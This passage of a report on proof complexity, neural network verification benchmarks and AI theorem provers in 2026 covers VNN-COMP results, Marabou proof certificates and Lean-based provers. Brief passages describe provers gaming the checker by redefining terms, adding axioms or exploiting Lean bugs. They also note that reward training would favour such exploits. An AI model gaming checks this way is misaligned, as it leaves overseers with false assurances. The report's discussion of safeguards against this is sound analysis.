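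ETH implies this assumption. Given a 3-SAT formula with m clauses, we divide the clauses into k groups and give each group a color. For each group, we make a node for every assignment to its variables that satisfies its clauses, and we connect two nodes of different colors if their assignments agree on all shared variables. The formula is satisfiable exactly when the graph has k mutually connected nodes, one of each color. Each group has at most about 3m/k variables, so the graph has at most about k · 2^(3m/k) nodes. An algorithm that runs in time f(k) times a fixed power of the number of nodes would take 2^O(m/k) steps for fixed k, and choosing a large enough k would make the exponent as small a fraction of m as we like. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Zane showed that it is enough to consider formulas where m is proportional to the number of variables, so this would refute ETH.

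The new algorithm refutes ETH in another way and does not solve the graph problem. Suppose the graph has five colors with 1,024 nodes each. Choosing one node of each color takes 50 bits, so an exhaustive search takes 2⁵⁰ steps. Writing the problem as a formula over these 50 variables requires a 20-literal clause for every pair of unconnected nodes with different colors. These clauses get longer as the graph grows, but the new algorithm requires a fixed limit on their length. Splitting a 20-literal clause into three-literal clauses adds 17 variables, and with up to 10.5 million such pairs, the formula could grow from 50 variables to about 178 million.

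The assumption W[1] ≠ FPT has still lost some support, because ETH was a major reason to believe it. W[P] ≠ FPT is safer. If it were false, dividing the variables into groups in the same way would give an algorithm that decides whether an arbitrary circuit with n inputs ever outputs 1, in time 2^o(n) up to a polynomial factor in the circuit's size. The new algorithm doesn't do this, because it handles only formulas with short clauses.

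### P versus NP in December 2026

P versus NP remains open, and experts disagree about how soon that might change. Fortnow advises readers not to expect AI to settle it soon (*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, Computational Complexity, 2026). Aaronson does not rule out a proof within days or months (*I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, 2026). His confidence that P ≠ NP fell from 97% to 95% when ETH was refuted, and rose to 96% after the proofs of VP ≠ VNP in November.

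In early October, OpenAI released solutions to 372 open problems. According to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), they include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which many results about approximation had assumed, but none brings P versus NP closer to an answer. In a public project that began on November 22, AI agents are working on P versus NP and checking their lemmas in Lean. Maier (2026), in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*, found that none of the project's six lines of research, including proof complexity, had yet produced a checked result at the level of its main milestones.

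VP versus VNP is the version of P versus NP for computing polynomials by addition and multiplication. For a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For an n × n matrix, both combine n! products, but the determinant subtracts half of them. VP contains the families of polynomials of moderate degree that algebraic circuits of polynomial size can compute, including the determinant. VNP also allows sums of exponentially many values of such a polynomial. The permanent belongs to VNP, and if it were in VP, the two classes would be equal.

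On November 23, Anthropic and then OpenAI released Lean-verified proofs that the permanent is not in VP. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) gives Anthropic's lower bound on circuit size as 2^Ω((log n)^(4/3)). This grows faster than any polynomial, but not by much. With the constant in the exponent set to 1, it equals n³ when n is 2²⁷, or about 134 million.

The result does not settle P versus NP because ordinary programs can do more than algebraic circuits. Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture?* (2026) explains that an algebraic circuit has to give the right formula for all numbers, while a program can manipulate 0s and 1s in any way. For example, a program that only needs to know whether the permanent of a matrix of whole numbers is odd can compute the determinant instead, since changing a sign never changes whether a sum is odd. Computing the permanent of a matrix of 0s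 and 1s is as hard as counting the solutions to an NP problem, but even a proof that no program can count them quickly would leave open whether a program can quickly find one. A proof of a strong, circuit version of P ≠ NP would imply VP ≠ VNP, but nobody has proved the converse.

The lower bound for the permanent also does not show that any proof has to be long. On December 5, Go Check Yourself's *Complexity theory and proof complexity* (2026) still listed superpolynomial lower bounds for Frege and Extended Frege as open.

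### What changed for practice

No working verifier has become faster. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the ETH-refuting algorithm will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning in practice. Clause-learning solvers are asymptotically slower in the worst case, because some formulas have only exponentially long Resolution refutations, but many formulas people want to solve are much easier.

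The refutation of ETH does leave more room for faster algorithms. For a split tree with s = 1,000 leaves and n = 100 unstable neurons, the Beame–Pitassi search has a bound of about 10²⁰ linear programs. A search with a bound of n^√(log s) would reduce this to about two million. ETH implied that no such search exists. None of the surviving assumptions in the table rules it out, though the weaker conjecture about 3-SAT probably would.

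## How verifiers perform and what checkable proofs cost

The best measurements of working verifiers come from the annual competition VNN-COMP. In 2026, α,β-CROWN won by solving 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, or 94%. The rules did not require checkable proofs, and verifiers that produce them still handle far fewer networks.

### The competition

An instance consists of a network, a specification and a time limit, and a benchmark is a set of related instances. Researchers propose benchmarks, and a benchmark enters the main track if at least half of the participating teams vote for it. The 2026 main track had 24 benchmarks and 467 networks. The average time limit per instance ranged from 20 seconds to 20 minutes across benchmarks.

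Ladner and colleagues ran 13 tools on rented cloud machines of equal cost. Most teams chose a machine with a graphics processor. The best tool on each benchmark got 100 points and the others got proportionally fewer, so a benchmark with 12 instances counted as much as one with 1,080.

### Results in 2026

α,β-CROWN, led by a team at the University of Illinois, uses a graphics processor to pass linear bounds through the network, and then branches and adds cuts where the bounds are too loose. It reported 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108 instances solved. Its developers, Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak, had Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code write it over two months. PyRAT solved 2,679 instances and NeuralSAT 2,637.

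Results on the collision-avoidance networks of Katz and colleagues show how much verifiers have improved. The original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 instances with a limit of under two minutes per instance.

α,β-CROWN solved every instance in 13 of the 24 benchmarks. Of the 209 instances it failed to solve, 190 came from five benchmarks, all of them image classifiers:

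| Benchmark | Networks | Instances | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | Two small vision transformers | 200 | 77 |
| CIFAR-100 | Two convolutional networks | 200 | 40 |
| CORA | Nine fully connected networks | 180 | 28 |
| TinyImageNet | One convolutional network | 200 | 23 |
| Challenging Certified Training | Six convolutional networks | 60 | 22 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The largest network in the competition, the image classifier VGG16, has 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN solved all 18 of its instances. Some of these instances allow changes to a single pixel, while others allow changes to all 150,528 input values. The vision transformers have at most 76,000 parameters, but α,β-CROWN failed on 39% of their instances.

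The certified-training benchmark came out of a larger experiment. Konstantin Kaulen, who proposed it, ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness questions about six networks trained to be verifiable, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per question. The verifier timed out on 2,994 questions, and those timeouts took about 35 days of computing time.

These timeouts can make it impossible to tell which of two networks is more robust. On CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 2/255, the verifier certified 66.0% of images for one network and timed out on 6.6%. For a wider version of the same network, it certified 60.3% and timed out on 14.3%. If all the images that timed out were robust, the wider network would be more robust, at 74.6% against 72.6%.

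### Why this does not contradict NP-hardness

NP-hardness concerns the worst case over all networks, so it places no limit on how many of 3,373 particular instances a program can solve.

Networks from the hardness proofs can be easy to verify when they are small. The SAT ReLU benchmark encodes 100 random 3-SAT formulas, half of them satisfiable, as networks with one hidden layer. Four tools solved all 100 instances, which are still manageable because the formulas have at most 100 variables. Soltanalian used an integer programming solver to find the exact maximum of each of 18 clause-counting networks with 72 to 188 ReLUs.

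The competition's instances also have features that make proofs easier to find. Six of the benchmarks use networks with at most six inputs, and α,β-CROWN solved 390 of their 391 instances, though some of these networks have more than 60 million parameters. Other benchmarks allow only tiny perturbations. MetaRoom tests whether a robot's classifier tolerates camera movement, but the camera moves by only about a hundredth of a millimeter or turns by a few ten-thousandths of a degree. α,β-CROWN solved 99 of MetaRoom's 100 instances. Several benchmarks also use certified training or similar methods that make networks easier to verify.

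A deliberately simple entry called SuperSimple gives an idea of how many instances need no search. It runs an attack and then computes bounds once, without splitting into cases. It solved 1,551 instances (46%), including 544 proofs, each of which is a tree with a single leaf.

The selection of instances does not always favor the verifiers. The α,β-CROWN team proposed or helped propose seven of the benchmarks, and in three of them it removed images that a basic bound could already certify. Another benchmark, ReluSplitter, rewrites networks so that stable neurons become unstable, which makes the specification harder to prove without changing the function. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck still solved all 120 of its instances.

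The solve rate therefore depends heavily on which instances the organizers include. It is good evidence about networks and perturbations like those in the competition, but not about larger perturbations or networks trained without regard to verification.

### Transformers and text

Transformers, the architecture behind language models, are harder to verify because fixing the signs of their ReLUs does not make them linear. Their attention layers multiply input-dependent quantities together and then apply a softmax. A verifier has to bound these operations too, and splitting on ReLU signs alone may never make the bounds exact.

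The vision transformers in the competition have only two or three layers. Their designers replaced the usual layer normalization with batch normalization, which is easier to verify. The networks classify about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. α,β-CROWN proved robustness to changes of up to 1/255 on 123 of 200 test images. The 200 images excluded any on which a strong attack succeeded or a basic bound was enough to prove robustness. A language model with a billion parameters is about 13,000 times larger than these networks.

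In the safeNLP benchmark, a language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network with 128 hidden units classifies the list. The verifier checks only the small network. The benchmark has two such classifiers, one that detects when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot and one that detects medical questions. For each sentence, the benchmark defines the smallest box that contains the lists for several rewordings. The verifier must show that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box.

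α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 1,080 instances. In 662 of them, the classifier gave the wrong answer somewhere in the box, though no actual sentence need correspond to that point. A proof for one of the other 418 boxes does not cover a rewording that falls outside the box, and it assumes nothing about how the language model chose the 30 numbers. Such a proof can be correct and still fall short of what a user would mean by robustness to rewording.

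### Answers without proofs

The competition accepts a claimed proof unless a rival refutes it, so unsound answers can count as proofs. SobolBox, one of the entries, evaluates a network at many points and searches for the most extreme outputs. If none of them violates the property, it reports that the property holds. Its developer describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound. The competition still credited SobolBox with 204 proofs, including nine on a benchmark of image generators, where no other tool had more than eight.

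The ViT results raise a similar question. A tool called ACT reported that all 200 images were robust and received full marks, compared with α,β-CROWN's 123. But ACT solved only 24.5% of the CIFAR-100 instances and gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. The ViT benchmark excluded images with easily found counterexamples, so other tools were unlikely to refute a false claim of robustness, and its designers warn that it may not reveal unsound verifiers. All 200 answers may be correct, but the results do not establish this.

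The organizers marked at least one answer as incorrect for eight of the 13 tools, counting missing counterexamples as incorrect. Agate had 955 incorrect answers, NeuralSAT 94, nnenum 58 and α,β-CROWN one, while Vibecheck had none. Agate's developer attributes its invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug in the code that wrote them out. α,β-CROWN's error was on SoundnessBench, which contains networks with deliberately hidden counterexamples that standard attacks rarely find.

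Rounding is another source of error. Verifiers manipulate large systems of equations in floating-point arithmetic, and small errors can accumulate. Suppose a verifier closes a case when the largest violation it computes is below zero. If the true value is 10⁻⁹ and the accumulated error is −10⁻⁸, the computed value is negative, and the verifier closes a case that contains a counterexample.

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that verifiers are usually too complex to be proved correct themselves. A verifier can instead output a proof that a much simpler program can check, so users have to trust only the checker. Ladner and colleagues list mandatory proofs as a long-term goal for the competition.

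### Proof production in Marabou

Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, added this ability to Marabou, a verifier from the same line of work as Reluplex. As far as they knew, no other neural network verifier had it. Marabou's proofs are the split trees described earlier.

The Farkas vector at each leaf tells the checker how to combine the network's equations into one equation that the bounds on the variables rule out. For example, suppose the combined equation is

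−b − 2x₁ + 2x₂ = 0,

and the bounds in this case are b ≥ 0, x₁ ≥ 2 and x₂ ≤ 1. The left side is then at most 0 − 4 + 2 = −2, so it can't equal zero.

In this format, rounding the vector can't make a false claim pass. Any combination of true equations is true, so slightly wrong multipliers only produce a different true equation. If that equation no longer gives a contradiction, the checker rejects the proof. This guarantee holds only if the checker uses exact arithmetic, which Marabou's built-in checker does not.

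The proofs also contain lemmas about individual neurons. For example, if f = ReLU(b) and f ≤ 5, then b ≤ 5. This step does not follow from the linear equations, so the checker has a separate rule for it. Lemmas reduce the number of splits, but Marabou stores each one when it derives it, even though the proof may not need it.

On the collision-avoidance networks, producing proofs increased the running time by 5.7% on average, and checking a proof was usually much faster than finding it. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that producing proofs also rules out some of a verifier's optimizations, because they have no counterpart in the proof format. The paper aims to make proofs shorter by basing them on an abstraction of the network.

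### Proof size and minimization

Memory was a bigger problem than time. In November 2025, Isac and colleagues ran Marabou on 180 questions about the collision-avoidance networks, with 16 GB of memory and a limit of five hours each. It ran out of memory on 57. The proofs it completed contained 302,021 vectors on average, counting both leaves and lemmas. Each vector has one entry for each of a network's roughly 600 equations, so an average proof stored in full at eight bytes per entry would take up about 1.5 GB.

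Their solution removes lemmas that the proof does not need. When a leaf closes, the program finds the lemmas that the leaf's vector uses, then the lemmas those depend on, and so on. It can discard the rest once the search leaves that part of the tree.

The program can also drop some lemmas that the proof uses, if the contradiction still holds without them. Suppose a combined equation requires a quantity to be 0, but the bounds make it at most −2. If a lemma accounts for 1 of that margin of 2, the quantity is still at most −1 without the lemma, and the proof remains valid. For each vector, the program drops the lemmas with the smallest contributions first, so that it removes as many as possible.

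The table gives averages before and after both steps. MaxLeaky is a wine classifier, and the robot networks steer around obstacles.

| Benchmark | Vectors before | Vectors after | Checking before (s) | Checking after (s) | Change in verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | 302,021 | 52,890 | 66.4 | 7.8 | +10.7% |
| Cersyve (control systems) | 163,592 | 51,284 | 13.8 | 2.6 | +6.9% |
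| CORA | 49,202 | 8,820 | 1,633 | 266 | +23.9% |
| MaxLeaky | 55,343 | 34,853 | 2.7 | 1.9 | −1.9% |
| Robot navigation | 25,550 | 8,017 | 0.32 | 0.11 | +5.4% |
| safeNLP | 55,067 | 10,119 | 5.9 | 0.96 | +1.7% |

On CORA, checking a proof originally took longer than finding it (1,633 seconds versus 1,278). Minimization made finding proofs slower but cut the total time for finding and checking by 36%.

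Marabou also finished more often with smaller proofs. On the collision-avoidance networks, the first step alone eliminated the memory failures and raised the number of completed proofs from 82 to 107. The proof for one question still either failed the check or ran out of memory, and Isac and colleagues suspect numerical instability.

Minimization removes only lemmas, and only after Marabou has derived them. It does not shrink the split tree, because a proof needs every leaf of the tree.

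Verifiers that produce proofs are still far behind those that do not. With the first minimization step, Marabou settled 151 of the 180 collision-avoidance questions in up to five hours each, while the best tools in the competition settled all 186 of theirs in under two minutes each. Hardware explains part of this gap, since Marabou ran on a single CPU and the competition's leaders had graphics processors. But Marabou was tested on the only four competition benchmarks where its proof-producing version scales reasonably well, and none of them involves a transformer or a large convolutional network.

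### Trusting the checker

Marabou's built-in checker is written in C++ and uses floating-point arithmetic, so it could have the same kinds of errors as the verifier. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024) rewrote it in Imandra, a programming language with its own theorem prover. Their checker uses exact arithmetic, and Imandra can prove theorems about the same code that runs.

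Desmartin and colleagues proved that if the checker accepts a leaf's vector, the linear constraints in that case have no solution. Their proof restates Farkas's lemma in terms of linear polynomials, a form that other proof assistants had already handled. A full guarantee would also require proving that the checker correctly confirms that the splits cover every case and that every lemma is valid. They proved several facts toward this but did not certify the whole program.

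The new checker is more reliable than the original but does not scale as well. An earlier version, described in *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023), let users trade some reliability for scalability. They could turn off the verified data structures to gain speed, or accept some parts of a proof without checking them.

In December 2025, Gokavarapu proposed a certificate format that does not depend on a particular verifier. The solver may use floating-point numbers internally, but it must output its multipliers as exact fractions. Besides Farkas certificates for closed cases, the format has certificates for lemmas and cuts. To certify that cᵀv ≤ τ follows from the constraints Av ≤ b, the solver supplies a vector y of non-negative numbers with yᵀA = cᵀ and yᵀb ≤ τ. For example, adding the constraints x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≤ 1, each with multiplier 1, certifies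 that x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2.

This format requires coefficients to match exactly, so rounding matters more than in Marabou's. If a proof needs the multiplier 1/3 to cancel 3x against −x, the rounded value 0.3333 leaves −0.0001x, and the checker rejects the certificate. A solver that works in floating point must therefore recover the exact fractions first. The format keeps proofs compact by rewriting each inequality with the smallest possible whole-number coefficients. The earlier bound of d + 1 nonzero multipliers for d variables limits the length of each infeasibility certificate, but not the number of certificates, which depends on the split tree. Gokavarapu contributes theorems, checking algorithms and worked examples rather than measurements on large networks.

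All these checkers treat the network as a function on the real numbers, so a checked proof does not rule out the floating-point attacks of Szász and colleagues.

### Learned branching

A verifier can use machine learning to decide which neuron to split next, as in the reinforcement-learning method of *Learning to Split*. A bad choice wastes time but can't make a proof unsound, because every split covers both signs of the neuron and so leaves out no inputs.

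The competition results do not isolate the effect of a better branching rule, because the tools also differ in their bounds, cuts and tuning. The possible gain depends on how much larger the current tree is than the smallest one. A better rule gains nothing on properties that the verifier can prove without splitting, like the 544 that SuperSimple proved. A learned rule also takes time to run. If it reduces a tree from 10,000 leaves to 4,000 but makes each leaf take 50% longer, the total time falls by 40% rather than 60%.

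The benefit of guidance also depends on what it decides. ACT uses a tree search to choose which open case to examine next. This can help it find a counterexample sooner, because the search stops at the first one. If the property holds, the verifier has to close every leaf, and only a better choice of splits, not a different visiting order, reduces the number of leaves.

No branching rule can produce a tree smaller than the smallest one the proof system allows. For the earlier example with 30 copies of a two-neuron network, a verifier that uses the triangle relaxation and closes a million leaves per second would need more than six years, even if it always branched optimally.

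## What AI provers have found so far

An AI prover has to come up with a proof's strategy, lemmas and definitions, whereas a learned branching rule only picks the next neuron to split.

### How an AI prover works

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus is a typical example. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, describe its simplest version as a loop between a language model and Lean. The user supplies a Lean file that states a theorem, with the placeholder "sorry" where the proof should be. Lean compiles such a file but records that the proof is incomplete. The loop then runs as follows:

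1. The model reasons about the problem and edits the file, often adding lemmas that also end in "sorry".
2. Lean compiles the file. If a step fails, the model receives the error message and revises the file.
3. If a session ends with gaps remaining, the model adds a note about what it tried, and the next session starts from there.
4. Once no "sorry" remains, a separate program confirms that the theorem is still the one the user asked for.

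The feedback in step 2 can make a large difference. *Numina-Lean-Agent* (2026) describes another prover, which solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates. On one problem, repeated revision succeeded in five rounds, while ten rounds of independent attempts failed.

The full version of AlphaProof Nexus can also send individual gaps to AlphaProof, an older prover that DeepMind trained by reinforcement learning. This training uses the checker's verdict as the reward, so steps that lead to accepted proofs become more likely. The full version also keeps a shared collection of unfinished proofs. Lean's yes-or-no verdict doesn't show which of these is closest to success, so a cheaper model compares them and ranks them like chess players. The search then returns more often to the highest-ranked ones.

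None of these models has to be reliable, because Lean rejects invalid steps. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes a language model in this role as a "tireless, fallible generator of candidates". When Tsoukalas and colleagues examined failed attempts, they found that the model often moved the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the theorem. It also cited results that did not exist. A reader might overlook such gaps in an ordinary paper, but in Lean each one leaves a visible "sorry".

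A prover may also pass the check without proving the theorem, for example by redefining a term so that the conjecture becomes trivial, or by adding the conjecture as an axiom. Adamczewski (2026), in *OEIS Open*, guards against this by compiling each submission in a clean environment, comparing its statement and definitions with a trusted copy, and allowing only Lean's three standard axioms. Users still have to trust Lean's kernel (the small program that checks each step), the comparison program and the isolation of the environment. Adamczewski also ran a second comparison program on one model's 147 accepted solutions. It did not confirm the solutions to five conjectures whose Lean statements had an unusual defect, but it accepted two proofs on which the first program had run out of resources, for a total of 144.

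### The record in mathematics

Tsoukalas and colleagues ran the full version of AlphaProof Nexus on 353 problems posed by Paul Erdős and collaborators, and it solved nine at a cost of a few hundred dollars each. One of the nine concerns the set of all sums a + b, where a is a number that uses only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 and b is a number that uses only those digits in base 4. The question was whether this set contains at least some fixed positive share of the whole numbers up to n for all large n. The prover showed that it does not.

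They then ran the basic loop on the same nine problems, and it solved all of them. The full version was two to five times cheaper on two of the six problems they compared in detail, but about half as cost-efficient on the other four. The comparison covers only problems the full version had already solved, so it can't show whether the basic loop would have solved different ones. Neither AlphaProof on its own nor the basic loop with smaller language models solved any of the nine. *h1* (2026), which tests another prover on the same six problems, points out that the published figures for AlphaProof Nexus leave out the cost of failed groups of attempts.

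Adamczewski's results also favor simple designs. The benchmark uses 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) that Tsoukalas and colleagues had translated into Lean. AlphaProof Nexus had solved 44 of them. Claude Opus 4.8, with little more than a command line, a text editor and Lean, solved 147 with a limit of $50 per conjecture. Part of the gain may come from using a model three months newer than the one in AlphaProof Nexus. Giving the models 476,000 mathematics papers to consult made no difference.

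OpenAI published the largest release on October 6, 2026. Its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes the results to an internal model. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups.

| Prover | Problems | Attempted | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
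| AlphaProof Nexus, full version | Erdős problems | 353 | 9 (2.5%) |
| AlphaProof Nexus, full version | OEIS conjectures | 492 | 44 (9%) |
| Claude Opus 4.8, simple agent, $50 limit | OEIS conjectures | 492 | 147 (30%) |
| Claude Fable 5, simple agent, $200 limit | Random sample of the OEIS conjectures | 100 | 44 (44%) |
| OpenAI's internal model | Open problems in many fields | About 4,000 | 372 in full or in part (9%) |

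Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) break down OpenAI's figure in *On mass-produced math*. OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved, or about 6% of all the problems it attempted, and reports special cases for another 27%. About 42% of the 372 come with a complete Lean certificate. Within four days of the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. Only 78 of the results are counterexamples, so most required a general argument.

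Claude Opus 4.8 spent an average of $10 on each OEIS conjecture it solved. If each of the 345 failures used up its $50 budget, the cost including failures was about $127 per solution.

On November 20, Levent Alpöge announced that Anthropic models had proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis. The original Riemann hypothesis implies that the number of primes up to n stays within roughly √n of a simple estimate. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean.

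### What the record implies about automatability

AI provers have shown that many statements mathematicians wanted to prove had proofs that a machine could find, often for a few dollars. These successes can't refute the cryptographic results, which imply that, if certain codes are secure, every polynomial-time prover for Lean fails on some statements with short proofs. The statements proved so far may all lie outside those hard cases.

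Failures are harder to interpret. Adamczewski lets a prover establish either the conjecture or its negation, so a failure can't be due to the conjecture being false. But the conjecture might be independent of Lean's axioms, in which case neither it nor its negation has a proof. Every proof might also be very long, or the search might have missed a short one. Claude Opus 4.8 solved at least 103 of the conjectures that AlphaProof Nexus had failed on, so those did have proofs that a prover could find. Likewise, mathematicians failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years before a proof was found.

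Testing automatability would require measuring how search time grows with the length of the shortest proof. Nobody knows that length for these problems, and the proofs that provers find give only an upper bound. Adamczewski measured how success grows with spending, and found that each tenfold increase solved roughly ten percentage points more of the conjectures. If that trend continued from 44% at $200 per conjecture, reaching 74% would cost $200,000 per conjecture. The trend does not show whether the expensive conjectures have long proofs or short ones that are hard to find.

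A language model selected the OEIS conjectures partly because they looked suitable for automated proving, and most have probably received little attention. Success rates on them are therefore weak evidence of how provers would perform on worst-case formulas or neural networks. AI provers have affected the theory of proof search more directly by refuting ETH.

### How long the proofs are

Barlark's *AI Writes Math Proofs Twenty Times Longer Than Humans Do* (2026) summarizes a study of 192 main theorems from OpenAI's agents and the main theorems of 51 human-led projects. For statements of similar length, the agents' proofs were about twenty times as long. Statement length is only a rough guide to difficulty, however. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, is very hard to prove but can be stated in one line.

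Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, investigated why OpenAI's proofs are longer by measuring the fully expanded proofs that Lean's kernel checks in 96 of OpenAI's projects. The main reason is that OpenAI's proofs call more automated tactics, which are small programs that fill in routine steps, often at great length.

OpenAI's proofs also reuse arguments less than those in mathlib, Lean's main library. If a proof needs the same 100-line argument ten times, writing it out each time takes 1,000 lines, while proving it once as a lemma and citing it ten times takes about 110. Aryal calculated how much this kind of reuse could shorten each proof and what share of that reduction the proof achieved. The share was 31% for OpenAI's proofs and 73% for mathlib's. Among proofs that call no automation, the figures were 55% and 86%. Intermediate claims lengthened 40% of OpenAI's proofs,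 compared with 13% of mathlib's.

The definition of automatability permits all this, because a prover may return a proof polynomially longer than the shortest. The extra length matters to people who have to store, check or maintain the proofs, but some of it is easy to remove. *Maximizing Algebraic Connectivity with 2(n−2) Edges* (2026) describes an agent that wrote about 240,000 lines of Lean in 18 days to prove a conjecture about graphs. Keeping only the files that the final theorem depends on left 29,938 lines. Isac and colleagues' method similarly shortens a verifier's proofs by discarding unused lemmas.

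Comparing the length of a formal proof with that of a human paper can be misleading. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. Andrew Wiles's original proof has 129 pages, but it cites many earlier results that a complete formal proof has to include.

### The objection to unread proofs

*Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (2026) notes that agents now write formal proofs too large for any one person to read and check in full. Reading the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, would take more than 16 years at ten seconds a line and eight hours a day.

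In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) argue that such proofs are a dead end. In 1979, they and Alan Perlis argued against formal program verification on the grounds that people come to trust a theorem by reading, criticizing and reusing its proof. DeMillo and Lipton think OpenAI's release confirms that argument, and they also raise objections about definitions, checkers and usefulness. Gavran (2026) revisits the 1979 argument in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, now that AI coding has made verification popular among engineers.

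Their example of a faulty definition is Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F count the corners, edges and faces. Euler's notion of a solid did not exclude a picture frame, for which the sum is 0, or a cube with a cube-shaped cavity, for which it is 4. A Lean proof can likewise be correct but use the wrong definition. On the base-3 and base-4 problem, AlphaProof Nexus first solved a version with an unintended meaning of "density", and Tsoukalas and colleagues had to correct the statement and rerun the system. Leech and colleagues wrote on October 10 that nobody had yet confirmed that OpenAI's formal statements matched the original problems.

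Reading a statement takes far less work than reading its proof. One of OpenAI's October papers proves a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis in 199 pages, but the theorem's formal statement is nine lines long and uses mathlib's definition of the zeta function.

DeMillo and Lipton also ask who checks the checker. During 2026, AI agents exposed bugs in Lean, and its kernel accepted an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about repeated arithmetic on whole numbers. An independent checker, Nanoda, missed the error as well. Aaronson agrees that a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit such bugs to prove something false. But Aaronson adds that, as of November 20, nobody had needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several results without one had been wrong. (This count evidently leaves out the Collatz disproof.)

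A sound checker's verdict does not depend on where the proof came from, so their objection goes too far when they list the language model's reasoning among the things a mathematician has to trust. Bugs in the checker are a greater concern when the prover is trained with rewards for accepted proofs, because that training also rewards exploiting the bugs. This is a reason to prefer very simple formats, such as Farkas certificates, for proofs of safety.

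DeMillo and Lipton's remaining objection is that an unreadable proof is nearly useless even if it is correct, because it tells readers only that the statement is true. Mathematicians read proofs for ideas they can use elsewhere, but someone who relies on a collision-avoidance network mainly needs to know that the proven property holds. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, had already made a similar argument about software, preferring an AI that proves its code correct to human code review. DeMillo and Lipton do not object to long, boring calculations or machine-assisted case analysis, and a verifier's split tree is a machine-assisted case analysis.

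Checking a safety certificate matters more than reading it, as long as people read the statement it certifies. But if the developers retrain the network, the old certificate no longer applies, and if it is unreadable, nobody may know which parts of its argument still hold.

### Proofs that software does not crash

AI provers have produced many certificates of this kind for ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic did the work with Theorem, a verification company.

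Anthropic and Theorem started from fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watches for crashes. Each fuzz test has an entry point, a small piece of code that passes inputs to the library being tested. Anthropic and Theorem turned these tests into theorems about every input up to a size limit, not just those a fuzzer tries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the theorems cover 239 entry points and all inputs under 64 MB. They state that the program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. There are more than 2 to the power of 500 million such inputs, so testing could never cover them all.

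OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, puts the total length at about 180 million lines for Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean. A program with 18,000 machine instructions took around 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. During this work, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

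These theorems only rule out crashes and similar errors, so a library that satisfies them can still return wrong answers. The theorems also assume a particular model of the processor and operating system. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficulty shifts to choosing the right specification and model.

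*log who watches the watchers* gives an example of a bug outside the model. Its author had a Claude agent attack a compression program written in Lean. The program came with a proof that compressing and then decompressing any file under a gigabyte returns the original. In 105 million test runs, the agent found no memory errors in the verified code. It did find a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that the program needs to run and that the proof assumed was correct.

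### From code to trained weights

A no-crash theorem, like a robustness theorem, states that something holds for every input in a large set. Claude proved no-crash theorems for inputs of millions of bytes, while α,β-CROWN failed on more than a third of its questions about small vision transformers. This is not a controlled comparison because the methods differ, but programs have an advantage that trained networks usually lack.

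Programmers normally have a reason to think their code works, and a proof can follow that reason. Suppose a program reads an input of n bytes in a loop, with a counter i that starts at 0 and a test that stops the loop when i reaches n. The programmer added the test to keep the program from reading past the end. The proof shows that i is less than n at every read, because the test has just confirmed it. This proof is as short for 64 million bytes as for ten. If the test is missing, the proof fails at that point, and the programmer can add the test.

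Training adjusts all of a network's weights together to reduce the error on examples, so nobody chooses individual weights for reasons like this. The network may be robust for some simple reason, but nobody has written that reason down, and there may be no explanation much shorter than the calculation itself. Fixing a violation is also harder, because retraining can change the network's behavior on other inputs.

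Lean can express theorems about neural networks. For example, Mao and colleagues formalized general results about what convex relaxations can and can't prove, but these results do not certify the weights of any particular network.

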